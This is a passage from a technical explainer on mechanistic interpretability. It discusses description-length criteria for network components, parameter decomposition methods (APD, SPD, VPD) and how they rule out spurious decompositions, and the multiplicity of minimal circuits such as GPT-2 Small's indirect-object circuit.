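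The formula depends on the total number of components only through its logarithm. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active component, so the formula favours few parts per input but hardly restricts the total number. It also leaves out the first part of the two-part code, the dictionary itself. That is reasonable if the dictionary is small compared with the data, but a lookup table with one component per input grows with the data. Naming one of its components takes only 30 bits for a billion inputs, so the formula alone doesn't exclude it.

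### When two parts count as one

Bushnaq and colleagues use nearly the same description-length objective to group rank-one subcomponents into components, with the number of groups k in place of C. A group is active wherever any of its members is. Their algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs of groups, strongly favoring the merges that give the lowest value of the objective. It then goes back to the point where further merging stopped reducing the objective.

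The rule for a single pair is easy to derive. Suppose two rank-one parts are each active *s* times, and a share *co* of each part's activations coincides with the other's. As separate parts they cost

$$2s\,(\log_2 k + \alpha).$$

A merged component is active whenever either part is, which is (2 − co)s times, and each time it has rank two:

$$(2 - co)\,s\,(\log_2 k + 2\alpha).$$

For a large k, we can ignore that merging reduces k by one. The second expression is smaller when

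$$\alpha < \frac{co}{1-co}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}.$$

With k = 1,024, log₂ k is 10, so the threshold is 20 for an overlap of 80% and 5 for an overlap of 50%. At α = 10, the pair with 80% overlap therefore counts as one mechanism and the pair with 50% overlap counts as two. If each part is active 100 times, describing the parts separately takes 4,000 bits in both cases. Describing them as one merged part takes 3,600 bits at 80% overlap and 4,500 at 50%.

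| Overlap | Threshold for α | α = 4 | α = 10 | α = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | one | one | two |
| 50% | 5 | one | two | two |

So α sets the trade-off between the number of components and their rank, and the number of mechanisms depends on both α and how many other groups there are. At α = 6, the pair with 50% overlap counts as two mechanisms if k = 1,024. If k = 9,972, the number of subcomponents in use in the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the threshold for α rises to 6.6 and the same pair counts as one.

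Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully because they could usually interpret the subcomponents without grouping them. Their algorithm also considers only parts that are active at the same position in the text, which may split real mechanisms. For instance, in the head that continues repeated sequences, the part that searches and the part it searches for may never be active at the same position.

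The choice of inputs matters as much as the exchange rate. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, a podcast interview with one of the method's developers, Filan described a car whose steering wheel and speedometer are both in use whenever the car is on. Merging them therefore saves an index and adds no rank, whatever the value of α. Sharkey replied that it depends on which function of the car one wants to explain. If the function is to get someone from A to B, removing the speedometer would change little, while the brakes matter only on some occasions and so form a separate part. He agreed that distinguishing all the mechanisms requires including situations in which some are used without the others.

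### What the code should transmit

When Braun and colleagues released their method, a reader objected to the rank term. Each component has a single attribution on a given input, so sending that attribution should take α bits regardless of the component's rank. A merged pair would then take log₂ C + α bits, not log₂ C + 2α. If that is right, merging shortens the code for any two components that are ever active together, and little would stop the components from merging into the whole network. Description length would then justify minimality but not simplicity, and the preference for simple components would have to be added separately.

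One of the developers answered that they wanted to encode the attribution of every rank-one piece separately, but agreed that this was still unsatisfying. Bob doesn't need the separate numbers to know which components to switch on, so it isn't clear why Alice should send them. The developer tentatively suggested that Bob might want to study what happened inside the network, and would like the shortest summary he can unpack without much computation.

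Bushnaq and colleagues later revised this account to include two kinds of recipient. The first studies a whole dataset, receives the dictionary at the start and then needs only the index of each active component. The second studies one input in isolation and needs the matrices themselves, whose description length is proportional to their rank. α is the weight given to the second recipient relative to the first.

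This justifies including rank in the objective, but α is now a weight rather than a number of bits. A rank-one piece of a 768 × 3,072 matrix consists of 3,840 numbers, or about 30,700 bits at eight bits each. If α were that high, two parts would have to coincide on about 99.98% of their activations before merging them reduced the total. Using a much smaller α is a judgement about what readers need.

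Rank is also a crude measure of how much a component does. Copying a list of 768 numbers takes a full-rank matrix, even though "copy the input" is a very short description. Filan points out that copying gets the same score as an arbitrary rotation and rescaling, and Sharkey said the developers weren't fully happy with the measure. The measure also ignores the nonlinear functions between the matrices, where much of a network's computation happens. Bushnaq and colleagues write that a short description of the weights used on an input is "merely a proxy" for a short description of the computation, and that they have no general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

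### Shorter proofs

One can instead measure the length of an argument about what the network does. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right on 99.92% of sequences on average. The researchers then devised 102 ways of proving a lower bound on this accuracy, and measured each proof's length by the amount of computation it required.

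The simplest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences. It is exact but very long, and requires no understanding of how the model works. The shorter proofs rely on what the researchers learned by reverse-engineering the models. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Because of the head's structure, a model that is correct on certain sequences with at most three different numbers must also be correct on the corresponding sequences with four. One proof uses this to avoid checking most sequences. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simple approximations and assume the worst case for the remaining error.

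| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Check only pairs of numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also approximate the attention matrix at low rank | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The last column, the researchers' measure of understanding, counts the free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure are correct. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. This is partly true by construction, since a proof that assumes more structure has fewer cases to check.

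A second result is better evidence. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter for models whose attention matrix was closer to rank one, as the explanation assumes it is. A short but inaccurate explanation still gives a valid proof, but the bound is loose. Counting active components doesn't link brevity to accuracy in this way.

The proofs that check only pairs of numbers establish an accuracy of at most about 70% on average, some 30 percentage points below the true accuracy. Much of the difficulty comes from small errors with no apparent structure. The attention matrix is a product of four matrices, and its largest singular value is about 620 times the next one, so a rank-one approximation works well. But when Gross and colleagues approximated the four factors separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, they could prove nothing useful. The errors mostly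 cancel, and the researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why. If so, a short description of a network has to leave out part of how it works.

### Compression and human understanding

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, develop MDL into a general theory of explanations. The data are the network's behaviour, and the model is the explanation. The first part of the code measures the explanation's complexity, and the second measures how much correction it needs to match the network. Ordinary MDL adds the two. Gauderis and colleagues instead look for the least complex explanation whose error stays within a set limit, because researchers know a network's weights exactly, whereas ordinary data contain noise.

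They apply the limit to each part separately, so an explanation must be detailed enough to reconstruct each part's computation to within a tolerance ε. If ε is zero, the reconstructed parts combine into the original network. If it isn't, errors can build up from part to part, and the results of Gross and colleagues show how quickly a worst-case guarantee can disappear.

The theory also divides complexity in two. The *representation cost* is the length of a description of the components and the wiring between them. The *interpretation cost* is the additional length needed to relate the components to concepts people have. A more compact decomposition shortens the explanation only if it reduces the representation cost by more than it raises the interpretation cost. If a new decomposition takes 700 bits to describe instead of 1,000, but its parts take 400 more bits to interpret, the explanation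 becomes 100 bits longer. This could happen if the new parts represent familiar concepts in a nonlinear way that is harder to read.

This rule, the *parsimony criterion*, follows directly from adding the two quantities, but the second depends on the reader and has no standard measure. Gauderis and colleagues discuss *explanatory optimism*, the conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned to explain its data. They also prove that compression always helps if the code assigns shorter descriptions to the decompositions that people find easier to interpret. The theorem doesn't need the conjecture, but it assumes something close to what one would like to prove, which is that decompositions with shorter descriptions are easier to understand.

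### Evidence of truth or convenience for readers

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, argue for treating simplicity as evidence that an explanation is true. They start from a case where two research teams gave incompatible explanations of how the same model performs a task, and both seemed valid. To choose between such explanations, they look for *explanatory virtues*, which they define as properties that reliably indicate truth, and they count simplicity as one. They also prefer explanations that are hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. They call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit increases its log-accuracy minus its complexity. If we measure both in bits, this difference is the negative of the length of a two-part code, so no small edit to a hard-to-vary explanation shortens the total description.

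People may measure an explanation's simplicity by the number of entities in it, its length in bits, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that these measures can rank explanations differently. They consider the number of entities the trickiest measure, since it isn't always clear what counts as one, and a very complicated entity counts the same as a trivial one. So even if simplicity indicates truth, the decomposition with the fewest parts may not be the true one. Calling simplicity a virtue in their sense also assumes that it indicates truth, which is the point in dispute.

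Part of the case for simplicity does not depend on that assumption. With any code fixed in advance, at most one in 2ⁿ strings has a description *n* bits shorter than the string. The chance that a random string can be shortened by 20 bits is therefore less than one in a million. If a short decomposition accurately predicts what a network does on new inputs, it has probably captured some regularity rather than succeeded by luck. But the network may compute with different parts. In the red-and-square example, a joint code takes 1.52 bits with either dictionary, although the network uses only one of them.

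Williams and colleagues draw on biology to question whether there is a single true decomposition. A firing neuron can be a single component of one mechanism, and its ion channels can form another mechanism inside it. Neither level is more real, and which one matters depends on what the scientist wants to know. On this view, when a larger SAE splits one latent into several, the result may just be a description at a finer level, though researchers often see it as a failure to find the true features. The exchange rate α would then set the level of detail, and it would have no correct value.

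Sharkey told Filan he hadn't made up his mind. When researchers design a toy network, the decomposition they intended seems to be the true one. But someone else could describe the same network with more parts or more complicated ones, and Sharkey would still call that an explanation, though a worse one. He said the shortest explanation may simply be the kind people prefer.

The pair of parts with 50% overlap suggests that both sides are partly right. Whether the pair counts as one mechanism or two depends on α, and so on what is useful to the reader. But if the decomposition is correct, removing either part doesn't affect the output when only the other is active, whatever the value of α. Merging the parts shortens the description by omitting this fact.

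## Spurious decompositions with few parts, and the methods that rule them out

Suppose a network has a single weight of 2, so it computes f(x) = 2x, and it only ever receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂. We can split the weight into three components, P₁ = 2, P₂ = 2 and P₃ = −2, which add up to 2. We then declare that the network uses only P₁ on x₁ and only P₂ on x₂. Each input needs just one component to give the right output, so by the number of components used per input, the split is no worse than leaving the weight whole.

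It is also wrong, because the network treats both inputs the same way. We can see the error by keeping P₁ on for x₁ and switching on some of the other parts.

| Components switched on | Total weight | Output on x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ | 2 | 2x₁ |
| P₁ and P₂ | 4 | 4x₁ |
| P₁ and P₃ | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 2 | 2x₁ |

Removing both P₂ and P₃ is harmless on x₁ only because their effects cancel. If neither part did anything on x₁, all four rows would give the same output.

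In two dimensions, a made-up decomposition can use fewer active parts than the correct one. Suppose one layer of a network multiplies points in a plane by the identity matrix I, which leaves them unchanged, and every point lies along one of the five arrows of the pentagon from the first section. We can split I into two rank-one parts, but most points need both. Instead, we can give each arrow u its own part uuᵀ, which maps u to itself. These five parts add up to 2.5 I, so we add a leftover part of −1.5 I to correct the sum. Every input now needs one part instead of two, so minimising the number of active parts would favour this decomposition.

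Bushnaq and colleagues describe a lookup table that uses the same trick for a whole network, with one invented component per training example and a leftover. Testing on new inputs would expose such a table, because it has no components for them. Braun and colleagues describe a version that is harder to detect, in which each component is an expert network for one task that the original network can do, again with a leftover. An expert in translation can also translate new sentences, so testing on new data from the same tasks wouldn't show that the experts are unrelated to how the original network works.

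### Every set that contains the important parts

The remedy is to require that *every* set of components that includes the important ones reproduces the output. Let g be a component's importance on the input x, from 0 to 1, and multiply each component by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1.$$

As in the first section, the mask can take any value from g to 1. The condition is then

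$$f\Big(x \,\Big|\, \sum_c m_c P_c\Big) \approx f(x \mid \theta) \quad \text{for every choice of } r.$$

The possible values of r form a box with one dimension per component. Removing all the unimportant components together tests only one corner of that box, and the original network is at the opposite corner. The stricter condition also covers the rest of the box.

For the three components of 2x, the masked output is 2x(m₁ + m₂ − m₃). It stays at 2x for every permitted mask only if all three components have importance 1. The made-up decomposition therefore uses three components on every input, while the undivided weight counts as one. In the pentagon example, no two arrows are perpendicular, so every input needs all five parts and the leftover, six in total instead of two. The condition doesn't forbid such decompositions, but it raises their count, so they are no longer minimal.

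The masks must vary independently. The first section described a component A that adds 3 to an output and a component B that subtracts 3. Halving both leaves 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so a test that scales all unused components by the same factor would miss them. Independent masks show that both matter, because removing only one changes the output. But if we merge A and B into one component, they share a mask, and we can remove the merged component without any effect. Whether the network "uses" A and B thus depends on how we group them. Bushnaq and colleagues mask every rank-one piece separately, which they acknowledge is stricter than masking whole components. They don't know whether this causes problems in practice.

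The condition also doesn't always determine which components are important. Suppose an output is a + b, capped at 1, where component A supplies a = 1 and component B supplies b = 1. Any set containing A or B gives the right output, so we can call either one unimportant, but not both. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* makes the related point that when a network compensates for damage, a part can be important by this definition even though removing it wouldn't change the output.

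What researchers gain from the stricter condition is that they can combine explanations of single inputs. If the set S₁ explains the output on x₁ and S₂ explains it on x₂, then

$$f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{c \in S_1 \cup S_2} P_c\Big) \approx f(x_1 \mid \theta),$$

because the union contains S₁, and the same holds for x₂. With the made-up split of 2x, the explanations are P₁ and P₂, and their union has a weight of 4, which is wrong on both inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to start with single inputs, merge the explanations into accounts of narrow tasks such as closing brackets, and continue towards the whole network. Editing a model relies on the same property. To make a model forget biology, one could remove the parts that matter only in texts about biology, but this works only if their removal leaves other texts alone.

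### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Nobody can run a network with every possible mask, so each method approximates the condition. The first one, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), estimates the effect of each component separately. Braun and colleagues repeat four steps during training:

1. They run the original network on a batch of inputs and compute the slope of every output with respect to every weight.
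2. They use the slopes to estimate how much the outputs would change without each component. For a network with d outputs, this *attribution* is

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_i \frac{\partial f_o}{\partial \theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Big)^2}.$$

3. They keep the components with the largest attributions across the whole batch, a rule known as batch top-k. With k = 1.28 and 256 inputs, they keep about 327, so some inputs get more components than others.
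4. They run the network with only the kept components and adjust these to bring the output closer to the original.

The complete loss is

$$\Big\|\theta - \sum_c P_c\Big\|^2 + \beta\, D\Big(f(x|\theta),\, f\big(x\big|\textstyle\sum_c s_c P_c\big)\Big) + \alpha \sum_c s_c \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p .$$

Here s is 1 for the kept components and 0 for the rest, D measures the difference between two outputs, and the λ are the singular values of component c's matrix in layer l. The last term is a smooth stand-in for the rank. With p = ½, the penalty is 1 for a matrix with singular values 1 and 0, but 1.68 for a matrix of the same overall size with two singular values of 0.71, so the term favours low rank.

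Attributions show that the split of 2x is made up. The slope of the output with respect to the weight is x, so all three components have an attribution of 2|x| on both inputs. The attributions therefore give no reason to keep P₁ on one input and P₂ on the other. The cancelling components A and B also receive equal attributions, and neither looks unused.

But a slope is accurate only for small changes, and ablation is a large one. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two words whose scores are equal until one component raises the first word's score by 10. The head then gives that word 99.995% of its attention, and the curve is almost flat there. Based on the slope, removing the component should lower the attention by 0.05 percentage points, but it would actually lower it to 50%, so the estimate is too small by a factor of about 1,100.

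The kept components can also match the network's outputs but compute them differently. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues therefore matched some of the network's internal activations too. They couldn't match all of them, because theories of superposition predict that unused components add noise to the activations, and that later nonlinear functions filter this noise out.

APD also has practical problems. Researchers have to choose k without knowing how many mechanisms an input needs, and the results on toy networks were very sensitive to that choice. The rank term shrinks the components, which works against the requirement that they add up to the original weights. Each component is also as large as the network. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues later decomposed has about 28 million weights outside its word embeddings, so 10,000 components would contain about 280 billion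 numbers.

### Stochastic parameter decomposition

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) replaces the estimated ablations with real ones and uses rank-one subcomponents, which need no rank penalty. Each subcomponent has its own small network that predicts its causal importance g from a single number, which measures how strongly the current activations point along the subcomponent's reading direction. At every training step, SPD draws a random r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent, builds the masks g + (1 − g)r, and compares the masked network's output with the original; one draw per step was enough.

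The loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sum}} + \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{all layers}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{one layer}} + \beta_3 \sum_c |g_c(x)|^p .$$

The first penalises any difference between the summed subcomponents and the real weights. The second measures the output error with random masks in every matrix at once, and the third masks one matrix at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The last pushes the importances towards zero. Without it, the small networks could set every g to 1, and the masks would never remove anything.

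Using g itself as the mask would be simpler, but the networks that predict g could then do part of the computation by selecting whichever invented component suits the input. With random masks, these networks can protect a subcomponent from ablation but can't switch it off. For the split of 2x, importances of 1, 0 and 0 give an output of 2x(1 + r₂ − r₃). This is correct on average, but its squared error averages ⅔x², whereas the undivided weight has no error. Bushnaq and colleagues report that almost perfect reconstruction is trivial to achieve when training includes masks equal to g, and they don't treat such reconstruction as evidence that a decomposition captures more of the network.

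Random masks also change how the sparsity penalty responds to splitting. If an autoencoder's penalty squares the size of each latent, replacing one latent of size 1 with two identical latents of size ½ halves the penalty from 1 to 0.5. Splitting a subcomponent in half doubles the penalty, because both halves remain necessary and have an importance near 1. SPD can therefore use exponents above 1, which make training easier.

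Even a subcomponent with importance 0 is partly on in almost every random draw, so training can still correct it. In APD, training on the output error updates only the kept components.

### Adversarial masks

Random masks rarely come close to the worst case. Suppose 1,000 supposedly unused parts each shift an output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. With random masks, the shifts mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by about 0.09. Keeping only the 500 parts that shift it up moves it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues found that training with random masks alone produced decompositions with this kind of weakness.

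Their method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), therefore also searches for harmful masks. A second optimiser adjusts the r values, clipped between 0 and 1, to make the output error as large as possible, while the main optimiser adjusts the subcomponents and their importances to make it small. The second optimiser takes three steps for each step of the main one and continues from where it stopped on the previous batch, because a fresh search each time would take too much computation. The loss still includes the random masks, which keep training from stalling early on and from reducing the error on the worst masks by increasing it on typical ones. At each position in each text, the method applies the random masks to a separately drawn random subset of the weight matrices.

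VPD also deals directly with the leftover part on which the made-up decompositions depend. For every weight matrix W, it defines

$$\Delta = W - \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

so that the subcomponents and Δ always add up exactly to W. The importance of Δ is fixed at 0, which means that the masks may remove any share of it at any time. A lookup table would need Δ to cancel its invented components, and the masks would keep breaking that balance. A further penalty keeps Δ small.

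These precautions matter more in VPD because its importance predictor is more powerful. A single transformer replaces the tiny separate networks. It reads the activations entering all 24 decomposed matrices and outputs 38,912 importances for each position in the text. Its published dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model under study. If g were the mask, a predictor of that size could perform much of the model's computation itself.

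| Term in the VPD loss | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Output error with the worst masks found | 0.5 |
| Random reconstruction | Output error with random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance | The sum of all importances, each raised to the power p | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Parts that are important on many inputs | 0.0001 |
| Leftover | The mean squared size of Δ's entries | 10,000,000 |

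The terms' weights don't show which terms matter most, because the terms differ greatly in size. The leftover term, for example, ended training at 0.0000024. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the importance penalty is easy to optimise at first and later comes closer to counting active parts.

### Circuits that share neurons

The frequency term is there because a rank-one matrix can contain more than one mechanism. If two circuits read from different directions v₁ and v₂ but write to the same direction u, then

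$$u v_1^{\top} + u v_2^{\top} = u\,(v_1 + v_2)^{\top},$$

which again has rank one. If the circuits never run on the same input, each input needs one part whether we merge them or not, so the importance penalty gives no reason to separate them.

Bushnaq and colleagues take an extreme case from a theoretical construction called ping-pong superposition, which fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers of 21 neurons, with only one circuit running at a time. The circuits come in groups of eight that share source or target neurons, so each group adds up to a single rank-one matrix. Eight merged parts would satisfy the other criteria as well as 64 separate ones, but each would combine eight circuits. They also saw signs of merging in real decompositions, where some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activations pointed strongly along the reading direction and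 the other when they pointed strongly the opposite way.

The penalty grows slightly faster than in proportion to how often a part is important. If s is the sum of a part's importances over N positions in the text, each raised to the power p, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c).$$

Suppose eight circuits are each fully important at a different 100 positions. Before dividing by N, the penalty is 800 × log₂ 801 ≈ 7,717 for one merged part and 800 × log₂ 101 ≈ 5,327 for eight separate parts, so splitting reduces it by 31%. Splitting can't continue endlessly because the parts must still pass the ablation test. The two circuits above pass if neither reads anything on the other's inputs, but two copies of the weight in 2x, one for each input, fail.

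Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula largely by trial and error, but they also give a derivation from numerical precision. Storing a part's weights with b bits each introduces a rounding error of size δ ≈ a·2⁻ᵇ. Suppose this error affects the output only at the n positions where the part is important, and adds about a′δ^q to the output error each time, with the same a′ and q for every part. To keep the total below a limit ε, we need

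$$n\,a'\,(a\,2^{-b})^q < \varepsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b > \frac{1}{q}\log_2 n + \text{constant}.$$

Frequently used parts thus need more precision. With q = 2, a part that is important four times as often needs one extra bit per weight. If we describe each input by writing out the parts it uses, we write out the bits of a part with n uses n times, so the total contains a term proportional to n log₂ n. The constant term in the part's bit count is multiplied only by n, so the ordinary importance penalty can absorb it.

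The derivation depends on counting a part's bits again at every use, which suits the previous section's recipient, who studies one input in isolation. If Alice sent the dictionary only once, the frequency-dependent term in the description length would be proportional to log₂ 800 ≈ 9.6 for the merged part and 8 × log₂ 100 ≈ 53 for the eight separate ones. The same argument about precision would then favour merging.

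### How strict the adversary should be

If the second optimiser could choose any masks for any input, the test would also reject decompositions that seem correct. In a network with superposition, circuits that aren't in use still disturb the output a little. The 1,000 parts that each shift an output by 0.01 could be such circuits. Normally their effects nearly cancel, so the network still works well. An unrestricted optimiser would move the output by 5 by keeping the positive disturbances and removing the negative ones. To pass the test, a decomposition would have to count every circuit as important on every input.

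Bushnaq and colleagues respond by making all inputs in a batch share the same r values. Random interference differs from input to input, so masks that move the output by 5 on one text would typically move it by only about 0.2 on another. A systematic flaw, such as the extra copy of the weight in 2x, causes the same error on every input, so shared masks still expose it.

They use fully shared masks only for evaluation, with a new search for every batch. In training, each r value is tied to a place in the batch and a position in the text. The texts change at every step, so the values have little chance to adapt to any one of them. The researchers say this takes less compute but is not principled, since the main optimiser might trap the adversary at a point where it no longer finds anything harmful. Shared masks can also miss rare flaws. A real flaw that affects one text in 10,000 will rarely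 appear in a batch, and even when it does, masks chosen for their effect on the whole batch may not reveal it.

How robust a decomposition needs to be is an open question. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest asking which ablations people would realistically perform when they study or edit a model, and on which inputs. They also concede that the "inactive" circuits are slightly involved in computing the output. They think a description that omits these circuits is still *mostly* faithful to the mechanism and much shorter, which they usually consider a good tradeoff. In practice, mechanistic faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on what people want to do with the decomposition.

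### Explaining gradients instead of outputs

A rival approach drops the requirement that the parts add up to the weights. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, look for directions in weight space that explain how the output would respond to small changes. For each input, they pick another input at random and compute the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the difference D between the two outputs. They then learn low-rank directions from which a few suffice to rebuild any such gradient:

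$$\nabla D \approx V_{\text{out}}\,\Lambda\,V_{\text{in}}\,\nabla D .$$

V_in converts the gradient into one number per direction, Λ keeps the largest 10% of these numbers across the batch, and V_out turns them back into a gradient. This is close to a sparse autoencoder applied to gradients instead of activations.

The trick with 2, 2 and −2 is impossible here, because a network with one weight has only one direction in weight space. But the method scales every direction to length 1, and the signs are arbitrary, so a direction doesn't specify how much of the existing weights belongs to a mechanism. That leaves no definite part to remove. Chrisman and colleagues instead move the weights along a direction and observe which outputs change. In a toy network that squares each of its inputs, moving along one direction mainly affected one output, although large moves also affected others.

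On the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, the method found one direction per feature, with a reconstruction error of 19%. On an attention block from a small language model trained on children's stories, the error was 40%, but many of the 100 directions still had a recognisable theme. For example, one mattered most for texts that ended in "Thank", where the next word is "you".

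Like APD, the method relies on gradients. A component whose effect has levelled off, like the one that raised an attention score by 10, produces almost no gradient, so the method could easily miss it. Chrisman and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that local approximations work as well as they do, and suspect this is because large networks have more parameters than they need. SPD and VPD avoid the problem of levelled-off effects by actually removing parts, but they test only a sample of the possible removals.

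### Do mechanisms add up in weight space?

APD, SPD and VPD all assume that a network's mechanisms, if it has any, add up to its weights, and that the unused ones can be removed in any combination. Braun and colleagues call this the *assumption of parameter linearity*. It restricts what can count as a mechanism. Suppose the network that computes 2x doubles prices on some inputs and distances on others. If these were two mechanisms, each would need the whole weight of 2, so together they would add up to 4. A linear decomposition therefore has to treat them as a single mechanism with two uses.

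With more than one layer, the assumption becomes more demanding. Suppose mechanism A has the matrices A₁ and A₂ in two successive layers, and B has B₁ and B₂. If we ignore the nonlinear function between the layers, the network computes

$$(A_2 + B_2)(A_1 + B_1) = A_2A_1 + B_2B_1 + A_2B_1 + B_2A_1 .$$

The last two terms belong to neither mechanism alone. On an input that uses only A, we can remove any part of B harmlessly only if B₂ is unaffected by what A₁ writes and A₂ is unaffected by what B₁ writes. Braun and colleagues point out that in current theories of computation in superposition, mechanisms add up without these interactions, apart from a small amount of noise. Their toy networks also satisfied this assumption approximately, and they regard it as an empirical question whether other networks do.

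If the network relies on the mixed terms, removing B's matrices will damage A's output, and the search will end with many active parts on each input or with large errors. That result would be hard to interpret, because it could also mean that the network has no separate mechanisms or that the optimiser failed to find them. A decomposition that uses few parts and stays accurate under the ablations is more informative, because it directly supports the assumption for the inputs and masks tested.

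## How many minimal circuits a network has, and how hard they are to find

Circuit discovery starts with a given set of parts, such as attention heads. Several small subsets of these parts may account for a behaviour equally well, and a search may stop at a subset much larger than necessary.

### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced this behaviour, called indirect object identification, to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They worked backwards from the output, replacing the signal along one path at a time with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, and noted which replacements worsened the prediction most.

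Their measure is the *logit difference*, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". It averages 3.56, and the model scores the right name higher in 99.3% of sentences. Some heads in the circuit detect that John appears twice. Others use that information to steer attention away from John, and three *name movers* copy the remaining name to the output. Two other heads lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps so that the model is less confident when it is wrong.

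When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, called *backup name movers*, had started moving the right name to the output, which they don't normally do. Wang and colleagues suspect the model learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

A circuit can match the model and still omit heads that could do the same job. Wang and colleagues used three criteria to detect such omissions. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the circuit C is intact, M the whole model, and C \ K the circuit without the heads in K.

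- *Faithfulness*: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- *Completeness*: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every set K of heads in C, so the circuit and the model react alike to damage.
- *Minimality*: for every head v in C, there is some set K of other heads such that removing v as well as K changes F considerably.

The circuit's logit difference is 0.46 below the model's, so it reaches 87% of the model's performance. Completeness is harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Random subsets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, gave small gaps. But a greedy search that built a subset one head at a time found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference, so the circuit isn't complete. Every head passed the minimality test, although some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference.

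Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads and the two heads that lower the score. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it is smaller and, by this measure, more faithful than the full circuit. But it doesn't behave like the model when whole classes of heads are removed, because the model recovers and the small circuit doesn't.

Wang and colleagues also tested the explanation on new sentences. If the model discards whichever name appears twice, repeating "Mary" should make it wrongly choose "John" more often. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, but the result supports the explanation of how the model picks a name.

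### When either of two parts is enough

In the previous section's example, the output is a + b, capped at 1, and parts A and B each supply 1. Either part alone is a smallest circuit. The circuit {A} is not complete, because removing K = {A} makes the circuit output 0, while the network still has B and outputs 1. The circuit {B} fails in the same way, so only {A, B} is complete.

| Circuit | Faithful | Passes the any-combination test | Smallest | Complete |
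|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | yes | yes | yes | no |
| {B} | yes | yes | yes | no |
| {A, B} | yes | yes | no | yes |

Either part passes the any-combination ablation test from the previous section, so the test doesn't show which one to choose. A penalty on the number of active parts makes the problem worse, because counting one of them incurs a smaller penalty than counting both.

The pair {A, B} meets Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion, because A matters once B is removed. So their "minimal" circuit need not be subset-minimal, let alone the smallest. They wanted to exclude irrelevant heads but keep redundant ones.

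The number of smallest circuits grows quickly with redundancy. If a computation has ten stages in a row and two interchangeable heads at each stage, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 smallest circuits of ten heads each. The only complete circuit contains all 20 heads.

Backup heads also make it harder to identify the circuit a network normally uses. Suppose head B does nothing unless head A is missing. Only A performs the task in the intact network, but {B} is still a faithful circuit, because removing A activates B. Ablation alone doesn't show which circuit normally runs, so researchers must also measure what each head contributes in the intact network.

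GPT-2 Small's MLP layers are redundant in another way. Wang and colleagues found that the model still did the task well when they removed any one MLP layer except the first. It could no longer do the task when they removed all the MLP layers after the first together.

### Counting every circuit in a small example

In a tiny network we can list all the circuits. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an example with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes:

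$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

The network combines all six nodes with ⊕ ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Equal terms cancel, so the output is x₂. If a removed node counts as 0, 16 of the 64 possible sets of nodes give the right output on all four inputs. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four strengths of minimality, and fewer circuits qualify as the requirement gets stricter.

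| Requirement, in addition to the right output | Circuits that meet it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal: removing some particular node breaks the circuit | 16 | all six nodes |
| Locally minimal: removing any single node breaks it | 8 | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal: removing any group of nodes breaks it | 5 | v₂, v₄ |
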